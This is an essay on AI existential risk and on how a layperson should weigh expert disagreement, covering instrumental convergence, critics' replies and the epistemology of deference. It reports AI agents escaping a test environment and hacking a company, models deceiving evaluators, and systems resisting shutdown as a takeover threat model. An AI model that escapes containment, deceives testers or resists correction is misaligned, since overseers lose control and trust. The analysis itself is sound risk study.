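# Whether to judge critics of AI risk by their arguments or by their standing

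## The dispute over AI risk and the choice it puts to a non-expert

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the case for worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton brought it to a wider public when he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it. Critics argue that the danger is small or unreal, or that the case for it is badly argued, and some of them are as distinguished as the people who raise the alarm.

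Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's systems. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe, and Hinton has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he does not worry about extinction "at all". Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, sides with LeCun. NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* takes its title from his verdict, and he told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023, according to Constantin (2026) in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

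New evidence has not brought the two camps together. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. In an interview that the Bulgarian daily 24 часа summarised in *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, Hinton likened the episode to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a warning before some future Chernobyl. LeCun thought it showed only that OpenAI had contained the agents poorly, since they did what their operators had asked. Most people cannot read the technical reports as these two men can, and they cannot settle the question by eminence because both sides have it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, tried to dismiss Hinton's standing by saying that a claim does not become scientific because a scientist makes it. Hinton answered, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams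 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), that nobody can calculate such a risk accurately and that Nvidia profits from rapid development.

### The core argument

The warnings rest on a chain of reasoning that has changed little in a decade. In outline:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals by themselves and that plan, persuade and invent better than people do.
2. Nobody knows how to specify exactly what people want, so some of these systems will pursue goals that people did not intend.
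3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal and commands more resources, so a capable system will tend to seek those things.
4. When people notice the mistake and try to switch the system off or alter it, the system will therefore have a reason to resist.
5. A system far more capable than its makers would win that contest, and people would get no second attempt.

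This list condenses the argument as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis of what critics say in the press. They illustrate the second step with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that his food did too. They also include a premise that the list leaves out, that an AI able to improve its own design might do so faster and faster and outstrip people within a short time. The research group AI Impacts, which has collected ten separate arguments for existential risk from AI, states its closest equivalent in four steps, none of which requires this rapid self-improvement. A critic who shows that runaway self-improvement is unlikely has therefore made the danger less sudden, but still has to answer the remaining steps. Refuting all five steps would also not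 rule out misuse, such as a small group designing a pathogen with an AI's help, which doesn't require the AI to have unintended goals.

Step 3 is the least obvious, and philosophers call it instrumental convergence. Swoboda and colleagues credit it to Bostrom and to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. An agent's final goals are what it ultimately aims at, and its instrumental goals are means to them. Agents with entirely different final goals can share instrumental goals, even if none of them is hostile. A system told to prove theorems and a system told to run a port would both be unable to do their work if switched off, and both would do it better with more computers. Each would also need to keep its original goal, since a theorem-prover whose makers turn it into a translator will prove no more theorems.

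*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people, while a very intelligent one would understand that its instructors wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live better. Hinton takes little comfort from this, because a system can understand what people meant and still mainly pursue its assigned goal, and taking control is often the way "to get stuff done".

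Instrumental convergence describes which actions would be useful to a system with a goal. Whether a particular system would take them depends on how far ahead it plans, whether it pursues any goal persistently, and whether its training has given it some other concern that outweighs the advantage. Much of the argument with the critics is about whether AI systems would take these actions.

### What the critics deny

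Critics leave the chain at different points, and some of them accept premises that others ridicule.

Some deny that dangerous systems are near. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He said progress would come gradually across many fields, without the sudden arrival of a superhuman machine (reported by 박, 2026, in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, for the Korean outlet iNews24). Claims about present systems will soon be out of date, so his argument depends mainly on the claim that progress will be gradual.

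The fullest defence of gradualness is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of applications and from adoption, and argue that the later stages move only as fast as people and institutions can change. Electric dynamos took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Unlike many who doubt the danger, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that capability turns quickly into effects on the world. The history is persuasive about the economy but less so about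 the core argument for AI risk, which does not depend on wide adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so from inside their developer's test environment, before any customer had reorganised its work around them.

Others deny that such systems would have dangerous goals. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. LeCun argues that the urge to dominate is a biological trait and does not come with intelligence, according to a summary on the French site Developpez, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines would want power for its own sake, but it does not address instrumental convergence, the idea that a system would seek control as a means to some other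 goal. Narayanan and Kapoor do address it. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignores the traffic laws, they argue, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with something important, so over-literal systems will never reach positions of power. The standard reply is that a clever enough system would behave well during testing and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem in which defenders have the advantage of being able to examine the system's internals. This is a real disagreement about whether testing can keep pace with the systems being tested.

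A third group of critics focuses on steps 4 and 5 and argues that people could always intervene. Steven Pinker advises against building a malevolent and tamperproof computer. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice the threat and turn the machines off (by 2023 he had come to think that AI could pose an existential risk, though mainly through misuse). Blake Richards and co-authors point out that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until somebody had automated the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish between intervening before a superintelligence exists and intervening afterward. They find early intervention sensible and note that people who fear AI recommend it too. They think critics who rely on later intervention underestimate a superintelligence, which by Bostrom's definition greatly exceeds humans in virtually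 all domains, including persuasion and planning, and so could probably obtain resources without anyone's permission.

But that reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and people equipped with AI have a great deal of it. Those worried about AI risk assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they try to make them benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent capable systems from gaining power, using audits, monitoring, circuit breakers, and access limited to what a task requires, all of which engineers already use. These measures may well suffice if no AI can greatly outdo people who have AI tools of their own, but if one can, the shutdown switch is weak protection.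 A reader could learn a lot by settling whether an AI can do this, but the question is among the hardest for an outsider to settle.

The last group of critics can accept all five steps but say that the subject does not deserve attention now. Ng thinks that talk of extinction could distract from practical safety work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, and he suspects that the industry uses it for publicity and to shape regulation. The researcher Timnit Gebru has made a similar complaint from a very different political position. Swoboda and colleagues set out the complaint as a formal argument and find its factual premises poorly supported. For example, investment in generative AI rose steeply alongside the warnings, but the success of ChatGPT explains both. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes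 while vetoing one on catastrophic risk, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that politicians are preoccupied with the far future. They concede that some distraction is possible. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. A cautious reader will allow for that, but can still check each premise of their argument.

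Even if concern about AI risk distracts from more urgent problems, that would not make the risk any smaller. A town may be right to repair its roads before its flood defences, but that doesn't show how high the river will rise.

### Credence and the weight of evidence

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. New evidence should change it according to Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

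odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a householder thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that a pipe is leaking behind the kitchen wall, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then a damp patch appears. A leak would produce such a patch 90% of the time, and without a leak condensation would produce one 15% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 6 to 4, which raises the householder's credence from 0.2 to 0.6. A neighbour who began with a credence of 0.01 sees the same patch, multiplies the odds by the same 6, and ends with a credence of about 0.06. Neither has made a mistake, and they differ because they began with different credences.

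Two features of the rule matter for disputes among experts. First, evidence that would turn up whether or not the claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. This is what is right in the accusations about motive, since a chip maker who would play down the danger in any case, or a campaigner who would play it up, gives us little information by doing so. Second, we can multiply ratios only when each one takes account of the evidence already counted. If the householder's brother looks at the same patch and also says "leak", he has not supplied another factor of 6. One of the people behind the AI Impacts list declined to poll readers on the likelihood ratio of each argument because the ten arguments overlap.

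So when LeCun dismisses the danger, how much this should reassure a non-expert depends on how much more likely he would be to dismiss it if the danger were small than if it were large. There are three main views on how a non-expert should estimate this. The first is to trust the people best placed to know, because their training and access make their opinions more accurate than a layman's own reasoning. The second is to judge the arguments themselves and give the arguer's reputation little or no weight once the argument has been made. The third is to weigh critics by their engagement, meaning whether they state the core argument in a form its holders would accept and answer the steps on which it depends. Many people who fear AI say the critics seldom do this.

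Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting numbers on any of this. Insurers can price car accidents because they have a record of similar accidents, and card players have an exact model of the deck, but there is neither for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They are right that the numbers, including Hinton's 10 per cent and Huang's near-zero, are personal judgements. But people who refuse to state a number still have some degree of confidence, and the odds rule is useful more for keeping track of what should count as evidence, and how many times to count it, than for producing precise figures.

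### Belief and action

Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may still favour precautions. Hinton's example is that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. In the same interview, which Common Dreams excerpts in *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he complains about critics who think he is predicting extinction when he is saying only that there is a serious chance of it.

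*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the argument with a smaller figure. It argues that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years, that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and that even a 1 per cent chance of such a technology within a decade justifies urgent research and precaution. The philosopher asks colleagues who dismiss AI risk whether they think the chance is negligible or think a non-negligible chance can be ignored, which few of them make clear.

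A rough formula shows where people can disagree. A precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

where p is the credence in catastrophe, r the share of the risk that the precaution removes, L the loss and C the cost. With p at 0.01, r at a tenth and eight billion lives at stake, the left-hand side comes to eight million lives. One commenter on the post attacks p, on the ground that any given decade is very unlikely to be the one in which superintelligence arrives and that present methods do not lead there. The same commenter also attacks r: researchers cannot make safe a technology that does not exist, and plenty of money is going into the attempt already. The second objection would stand even if the first failed.

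Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject the calculation as a basis for policy. Besides their doubts about p, they argue that r may be negative. Licences and other restrictions meant to keep powerful AI in few hands would concentrate power and leave many applications dependent on the same few models, which would make some disasters more likely. L is also so large that it can outweigh everything else in the sum, including the liberties a restriction takes away. They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it.

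Their programme nevertheless includes measures that they expect to help whichever side is right about superintelligence, such as early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in three could both vote for all of these measures, but they would still disagree about whether to license the largest models.

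## The case for trusting those best placed to know

People who notice a murmur in the chest or a rattle in the engine usually ask an expert. Philosophers have tended to treat relying on experts as second best to having the evidence oneself. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argues that it is often the most rational option, and the argument extends to anyone wondering whether to believe Hinton or LeCun.

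Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct. He could gather the evidence for some of them, but life is too short to gather it for all, and he doubts he could ever manage the mathematics of relativity. He still considers these beliefs rational. He argues that a layperson has good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to believe that someone else has good reason to believe it. She need not understand that person's reasons, as long as she has grounds for thinking he has done the necessary inquiry. Anyone who denies this has to say that people become less rational as their culture learns more, because each person then holds a smaller share of the evidence.

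Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists collected the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper.

Hardwig concludes that a layperson who acknowledges someone as the expert cannot rationally refuse to defer. She may raise objections, but only the expert can judge them, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her. Her one way out is to charge the expert with bias, bad faith or covering for colleagues. Hardwig thinks such charges matter more coming from a layperson than from a peer, because a layperson can't test a biased expert's argument for herself. So Nvidia's profits are a fair concern for a listener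 who can't check Jensen Huang's argument, but they don't answer the argument for one who can.

### Why one's own judgement may do worse

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Huemer (2005) compares three strategies for someone who wants a true belief about a public controversy or, failing that, wants to avoid a false one. Credulity means adopting the view most experts hold. Scepticism means withholding judgement. Critical thinking means assessing the evidence and arguments oneself, without giving any weight to whether experts endorse them.

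Huemer thinks critical thinking, which textbooks recommend, is seldom the best way to form a belief. If one instrument is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and there is time to use only one, the first is the better choice, even if the second is one's own judgement. Where the experts agree, a critical thinker who reaches their conclusion has gained nothing, one who reaches a different conclusion is probably wrong, and one who cannot decide has probably missed a truth she could have learned from them. Where the experts disagree, Huemer recommends scepticism. If people with more knowledge and more time cannot agree, they are probably not reliable on that question, and a layperson is unlikely to be reliable on it either.

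He also asks professors who teach critical thinking whether they would adopt a position in ethics because a sincere undergraduate, trained in their own course, had studied the matter and arrived at it. If they would not, they do not think the method is reliable when the student uses it, and it is hard to see why the student should think so.

One could consult the experts and then add one's own reading of the arguments. Huemer replies that one's own reading deserves less weight than a single typical expert's, that it would barely change the total once all the experts were counted, and that people tend to give it far too much weight. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, gives a more exact reason against adding it. In the paper's example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees and have told each other everything they know about a particular tree. Adam's credence that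 it is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should settle on 0.6, because over ten thousand such trees he would make smaller errors that way than by favouring either of them. Adam knows everything the outsider knows about the pair, so he should settle on 0.6 too. His 0.8 already reflects his reasons, so if he takes the average and then raises it because the shape of the leaves still seems decisive to him, he counts that evidence twice.

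Lewis calls the resulting position epistemic modesty. It holds that your own conviction should count for no more than that of any one other person equally well placed to judge. He applies it to arguments that seem to settle a question immediately. A student who has just learned why a minimum wage must destroy jobs soon discovers that economists, who have certainly heard the argument, disagree about minimum wages. The same reasoning applies to both sides of the dispute over AI risk. Hinton is familiar with LeCun's remark that the urge to dominate is biological, and he remains worried. Instrumental convergence is also an old idea, and plenty of able computer scientists remain calm despite knowing of it. A newcomer who thinks either point is decisive should suspect that the other side knows something about it that she doesn't.

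Lewis argues that expert bias, the usual reason given for not deferring to experts, is no reason to trust laypeople instead. If ideology distorts professional economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too, and the professionals still know more. He accepts that mavericks are sometimes right, but thinks that even people with a reputation for correct contrarian views are wrong more often than right when they challenge a consensus. Researchers can also defer to others and still think for themselves. A researcher might give a claim a credence of 0.8 on her own assessment and work on it for years, yet put it at 0.3 after taking everyone else's views into account. Without people who do this, there would be no new evidence for anyone to defer to.

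One objection to both men is that most specialists in the theory of knowledge reject such strong views, so someone who defers to experts on everything should also defer to them on this, and stop deferring. Huemer answers that he is addressing the specialists, who must weigh his argument before a layperson can adopt their verdict. Lewis exempts the rules of modesty from modesty, which he admits is inelegant. Neither reply is very satisfying, but the objection does not weaken the claim that patients do better with their doctor's diagnosis than with their own.

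### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

A layperson who has learned what an authority thinks still has to decide what to do with the reasons she had before. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), borrows an answer from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. She argues that the fact that an authority believes something is a reason that replaces the layperson's other reasons and is not simply added to them, a claim that philosophers call preemption. This reason does not depend on what the authority believes. If the authority had believed the opposite, the layperson would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. On Zagzebski's account, the authority has this status because the layperson conscientiously judges that she is more likely to form beliefs that survive her later reflection if she believes what the authority believes.

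Jennifer Lackey rejects this and has defended the rival claim that a layperson should weigh an authority's opinion as one more piece of evidence, along with everything else she knows. In *To preempt or not to preempt* (2016), she argues more cautiously that no general policy is right, either always replacing one's own reasons with the authority's or always adding the authority's to them.

Huemer's example of two instruments shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time and the layperson 60%, their errors are independent, and the layperson starts from even odds. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the expert's opinion and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the layperson's own.

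| | Credence if she replaces her reasons | Credence if she weighs both |
|---|---|---|
| Expert says yes, she thinks yes | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Expert says yes, she thinks no | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Weighing both opinions is more accurate, but in this case it never leads her to side against the expert. The gain in accuracy also shrinks if her reasons come from the same facts as his. In the extreme case, the expert's opinion screens off hers, meaning that hers adds nothing once she knows his. Lewis compares this to reading a sundial after looking at an atomic clock. Preemption is therefore a sensible rule for someone who can't trust herself to give her own opinion the small weight it deserves.

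Zagzebski's preemption rule, on which an authority's belief replaces a layperson's own reasons, works badly where those reasons are strong. A patient whose excellent doctor tells her to take four thousand pills a day has learned that something is wrong with the doctor. Defenders of preemption answer that she may use general knowledge to decide whether he still counts as an authority, but then she is relying on her own reasons again. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) raises a different difficulty, which arises when the layperson and the authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. Preemption would have her discard good reasons that the authority shares. Overall, the argument favours Lackey's view that expert opinion is evidence. Zagzebski's rule approximates that view when the expert is far more competent than the layperson and is behaving normally.

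### What a layperson can observe

The argument so far has assumed that the layperson knows who the experts are. Hardwig admits that a layperson could expose only the more obvious quacks by asking questions. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could justifiably trust one of two rival experts more than the other, and examines five sources of evidence.

A novice can compare two experts by reading their arguments or watching them debate. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. The novice will also struggle to judge how strongly those premises support the conclusion. But she can see whether one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman treats as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. Speed and fluency are even weaker signs, since coaching can produce both.

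**Agreement by other experts.** Polls, petitions and open letters are easy to find, but the value of the experts' agreement depends on how they came to their opinions, which is much harder to find out.

**Credentials and the judgement of third parties.** A novice can look up degrees, posts and prizes, or ask other specialists whom they rate highly. Goldman regards this as another form of agreement among experts, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the claims that the examiners consider fundamental. A prize is evidence only about the work that earned it, and Hinton and LeCun, who disagree about AI risk, shared the Turing Award.

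An expert's interests and biases are often among the easiest things for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader should therefore learn far less from a favourable company study than from an unfavourable one. A bias that runs through a whole field is harder to see. Goldman notes that researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders. This could be equally true of people paid to study AI catastrophe and people paid to build AI systems.

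Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best source of evidence for a novice deciding whom to trust. A novice can't check an expert's answers while they are esoteric, meaning that only experts can judge them, but some later become exoteric, meaning that anyone can. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will know. A person who keeps getting such questions right, especially questions with thousands of possible answers, must have knowledge that others lack, and the people she trains probably have some of it too. A prediction of human extinction becomes exoteric too late to be of use, so a reader has to rely on how well the experts did with nearer questions, such as how fast AI would improve.

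*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* rejects attempts by novices to rate conflicting experts, because novices who try will not reliably reach a better justified judgement. Goldman calls his own results mixed. His sources of evidence work well against cranks, who tend to fail on several at once. They give a novice much less to go on when the choice is between two eminent scientists with matching prizes, and with supporters and interested parties on both sides.

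### Counting heads

Numbers look like the natural way to break the tie. Suppose a reader begins undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, on whether the danger from AI is small. She then learns that ten researchers dissent from the warnings, and she gives each dissent a likelihood ratio of 2. If they formed their opinions independently, she can multiply the ten ratios:

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

Her odds are now 1,024 to 1 and her credence is above 0.99. But if nine of the ten are repeating what the first one told them, they add no evidence, so her odds are 2 to 1 and her credence is 0.67. If the nine did some thinking of their own, so that each multiplies her odds by 1.2 once she has counted the first, her odds are about 10 to 1. The headline "ten researchers dismiss AI risk" would be accurate in all three cases.

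Goldman proves the general point. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be the facts that one expert and then another believes it. The likelihood ratio for both together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

The first bracket is what the reader learns from the first expert, and the second is what the other expert adds. Suppose the first is a guru and the second a disciple who believes whatever the guru believes. The disciple is certain to agree whether H is true or false, so the second bracket is 1/1 and he adds nothing. The same is true if he agrees with the guru 80% of the time when the guru is right and 80% of the time when the guru is wrong, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A disciple adds weight only if he is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong, either because he did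 his own experiment or because he heard the guru's reasons and looked hard for faults in them.

Goldman concludes that a small group of careful, independent thinkers can outweigh a large group of followers, and that creationists would not deserve more trust than evolutionary biologists even if they outnumbered them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a novice could presume that experts had formed their views independently until she had evidence against it. Goldman answered that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party, even when they don't influence each other. This is probably true of AI researchers too.

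Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this is false as a general rule, that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that his examples are unpersuasive. The principle can mislead when we are unsure how good a judge the guru is. Suppose he is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 50% of the time. A disciple never examines H, but he has some ability to pick teachers, and would follow a good judge with probability 0.8 and a poor one with probability 0.4. The guru's opinion alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Adding the disciple's raises it to 0.46/0.14, or about 3.3. Goldman's formula still holds, because the disciple is more likely to agree when H is true, but a reader who dismissed him as a mere follower would have ignored evidence. However many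 disciples agree, they can only show that the guru is a good judge, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Coady ends with a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. He also grants that Goldman's principle points towards an important truth, which he illustrates with what economists call an information cascade. In a cascade, people choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. After two or three matching choices, it can be rational for everyone who follows to ignore their private information and join in, so a long run of agreement holds hardly more information than the first few choices.

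Modest people are especially likely to cause this double-counting. In Lewis's example, Adam's estimate is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Beatrice follows Lewis's advice and moves to 0.6, while Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie, who privately thinks 0.4, then averages their current estimates with his own and gets 0.6. The average of the three original judgements is 0.53, and Charlie's figure is higher because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis recommends that people publish their unadjusted judgement and keep the adjusted figure for their own use. Few of the eminent people who give journalists their odds of catastrophe make clear which figure they are giving.

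Averaging is also the wrong rule when people hold different evidence. Lewis borrows a case in which two coins have both landed heads and each of two people has seen one of them. Each reports a 1/2 chance that both are heads. The average is 1/2, but both coins must be heads, since anyone who had seen a tail would have said 0. When experts have each found something new, a reader has reason to multiply their odds. When ten experts have read the same papers and each come away at 2 to 1, she has reason to settle near 2 to 1, with some confidence that their individual mistakes have cancelled out. Researchers who comment on AI catastrophe mostly draw on the same published arguments, so any agreement among them is closer to the second case.

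### When the experts divide

Hardwig acknowledges that if the best experts disagree, the layperson must either suspend belief or form one on some basis that is not rational. Huemer agrees about suspending belief, and simple arithmetic supports his reason. If twenty experts were each right 80% of the time and judged independently, they would split ten to ten about once in 500 questions. A reader who sees an even split should conclude that the experts are much less reliable on this question than on others, or that they divide into schools whose members do not judge independently.

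But a voter who suspends belief still doesn't know what to do about an AI bill, and the modest view gives her more guidance. Lewis would have her spread her credence across the camps. If Hinton's 10 per cent represents one side and 0.1 per cent represents a critic who thinks the danger negligible, equal weights give her a credence of about 5 per cent. Trusting the critic's side four times as much lowers it to 2 per cent, and trusting Hinton's side four times as much raises it to 8. The result also depends on the method of averaging. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters prefer, gives 1 per cent instead of 5. Lewis concedes that simple averaging is not quite the right rule and that nobody has settled on a better one.

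These figures are rough, but they limit how far a critic's standing can lower a reader's estimate of the risk. To get from the simple average down to 0.2 per cent, the reader would have to give Hinton's side only about 1 per cent of the weight. Hinton is as eminent as LeCun, so LeCun's standing can't justify that weighting. For the same reason, citing Hinton can't justify near-certainty of doom. Deferring to experts in a divided field leads to a middling credence, and anyone who wants to be more confident in either direction needs another reason to prefer one camp.

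It is hard to decide which experts to trust without looking at the subject itself. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether there would soon be explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Specialists in explosives would have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To know that the physicists were the right people to ask, one had to know that the question was about physics. Anyone deciding which specialists are relevant to AI risk faces a similar choice. Lewis also observes that most philosophers are atheists while most philosophers of religion are theists, and he discounts the second group because believers may be more likely to take up the subject. That discount is a judgement about how people came to their beliefs. He grants that such adjustments come close to weighing the arguments directly, and that they give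 a person plenty of room to arrive at the answer she wanted. As a compromise, he suggests that she work out for herself how the considerations fit together and defer to the experts on how much weight each one deserves.

Huemer allows an exception that bears on critics of AI risk. If a question is not very hard for someone who examines the arguments properly, and a substantial share of the experts have made no serious effort to do so, perhaps from bias, a layperson may do better to examine the arguments herself. People who fear AI say this describes the critics, while Ng and others accuse the people issuing the warnings of bias. A reader can't test either accusation by looking up credentials and has to read what each side wrote.

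## The case for judging the arguments themselves

Someone who has read both sides has two kinds of evidence about AI risk: the arguments and the standing of the people who made them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit outside academia. He argued in a 2007 essay that anyone who fully understands an argument can learn almost nothing more from the reputation of the person making it.

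In his example, a man called Arthur hears two people make surprising statements about rocks without giving reasons. One is a famous geologist, and the other is a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes. Arthur thinks the geologist's statement is 90% likely to be true and the boy's 10%. Two strangers then make surprising statements about physics. One gives a detailed explanation with references, while the other's argument relies on several leaps of faith. Each insists that he couldn't give anyone a better explanation. Arthur again gives the first statement 90% and the second 10%.

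Now suppose he asks for the information missing from each case. The geologist and the boy both give full technical arguments, equally good, and the references check out. The two strangers turn out to have the same credentials. The geologist's advantage in credibility over the boy nearly disappears, but the stranger with the better physics argument keeps the advantage over the other, whether both are physicists or both are clowns.

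### Why a known argument makes standing redundant

True claims tend to have good arguments and evidence in their favour, and experts tend to notice good arguments. An outsider who knows only that an expert believes a claim can therefore infer that there is probably a good argument for it, and so that it is probably true. If she can see the argument itself, she learns nothing more from the expert's belief, because the truth of the claim could affect his belief only through the argument.

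Let T be the claim that the statement is true, A the argument and E the fact that the expert believes it. Then

P(T | A, E) = P(T | A)

This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives

P(T | A, E) = P(T | A) × P(E | A, T) / P(E | A)

If the expert responds only to the argument, then given that argument, he is just as likely to believe the claim if it is false as if it is true. P(E | A, T) therefore equals P(E | A), and the fraction is 1. For the same reason, the belief of Goldman's disciple added no evidence beyond his guru's.

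Yudkowsky gives the example of a garden sprinkler that makes the pavement slippery. When the sprinkler is on, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 90%. It is on for 10% of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who also knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90% rather than average the two figures, because the night mattered only by making the sprinkler more likely to be on.

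LeCun's Turing Award is a reason to expect that he has a good argument against AI risk. But if he then argues that the urge to dominate is biological, and a reader sees that this does not address instrumental convergence, the award can't make up for what the argument leaves out. Nor can Hinton's prizes make up for any gap in the argument that people would get no second attempt.

Yudkowsky attaches conditions to the principle of judging the arguments themselves. The person judging has to be able to follow the technical arguments, or they are only impressive noises. Experts are also more likely to know of counter-evidence that an argument leaves out. He would trust a statement about probability slightly more from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from himself, because Jaynes had fifty more years of experience. But he also found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and in that case the algebra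 was enough to settle who was right.

The speaker must also have given his whole case, and often he hasn't. An expert may tell a journalist only a small part of what convinced him. The middle box then covers both the reasons he has and the reasons he has stated, and only the reasons he has can screen off his opinion. Someone who has watched LeCun for ten minutes on television should still treat his confidence as some evidence of reasons he didn't have time to give.

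### Sending readers to the arguments about AI

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this approach in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They place Hinton and the more than 300 AI scientists who signed a 2023 statement on the risk on one side, and LeCun and Ng on the other. They report that Hinton's independent estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50 per cent. (The 10 per cent he gives elsewhere might already allow for his colleagues' views.) Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to examine each side's arguments, and to treat explanations of why the experts disagree as an afterthought.

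Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the disagreement among experts to the immaturity of the field. Experts in a mature technical field rarely disagree this deeply about how a machine will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked global catastrophe, whereas the three winners of the Turing Award for deep learning split two to one on the danger from AI. They conclude that AI research is still at the stage of alchemy. Immaturity usually makes a technology safer. Physicists who are still arguing about the basic properties of matter, for example, cannot build an atomic bomb. But AI companies grow their systems by training them and do not need to understand how they work inside. If Anyone Builds It compares this to physicists somehow growing larger and larger bombs while still arguing about the principles.

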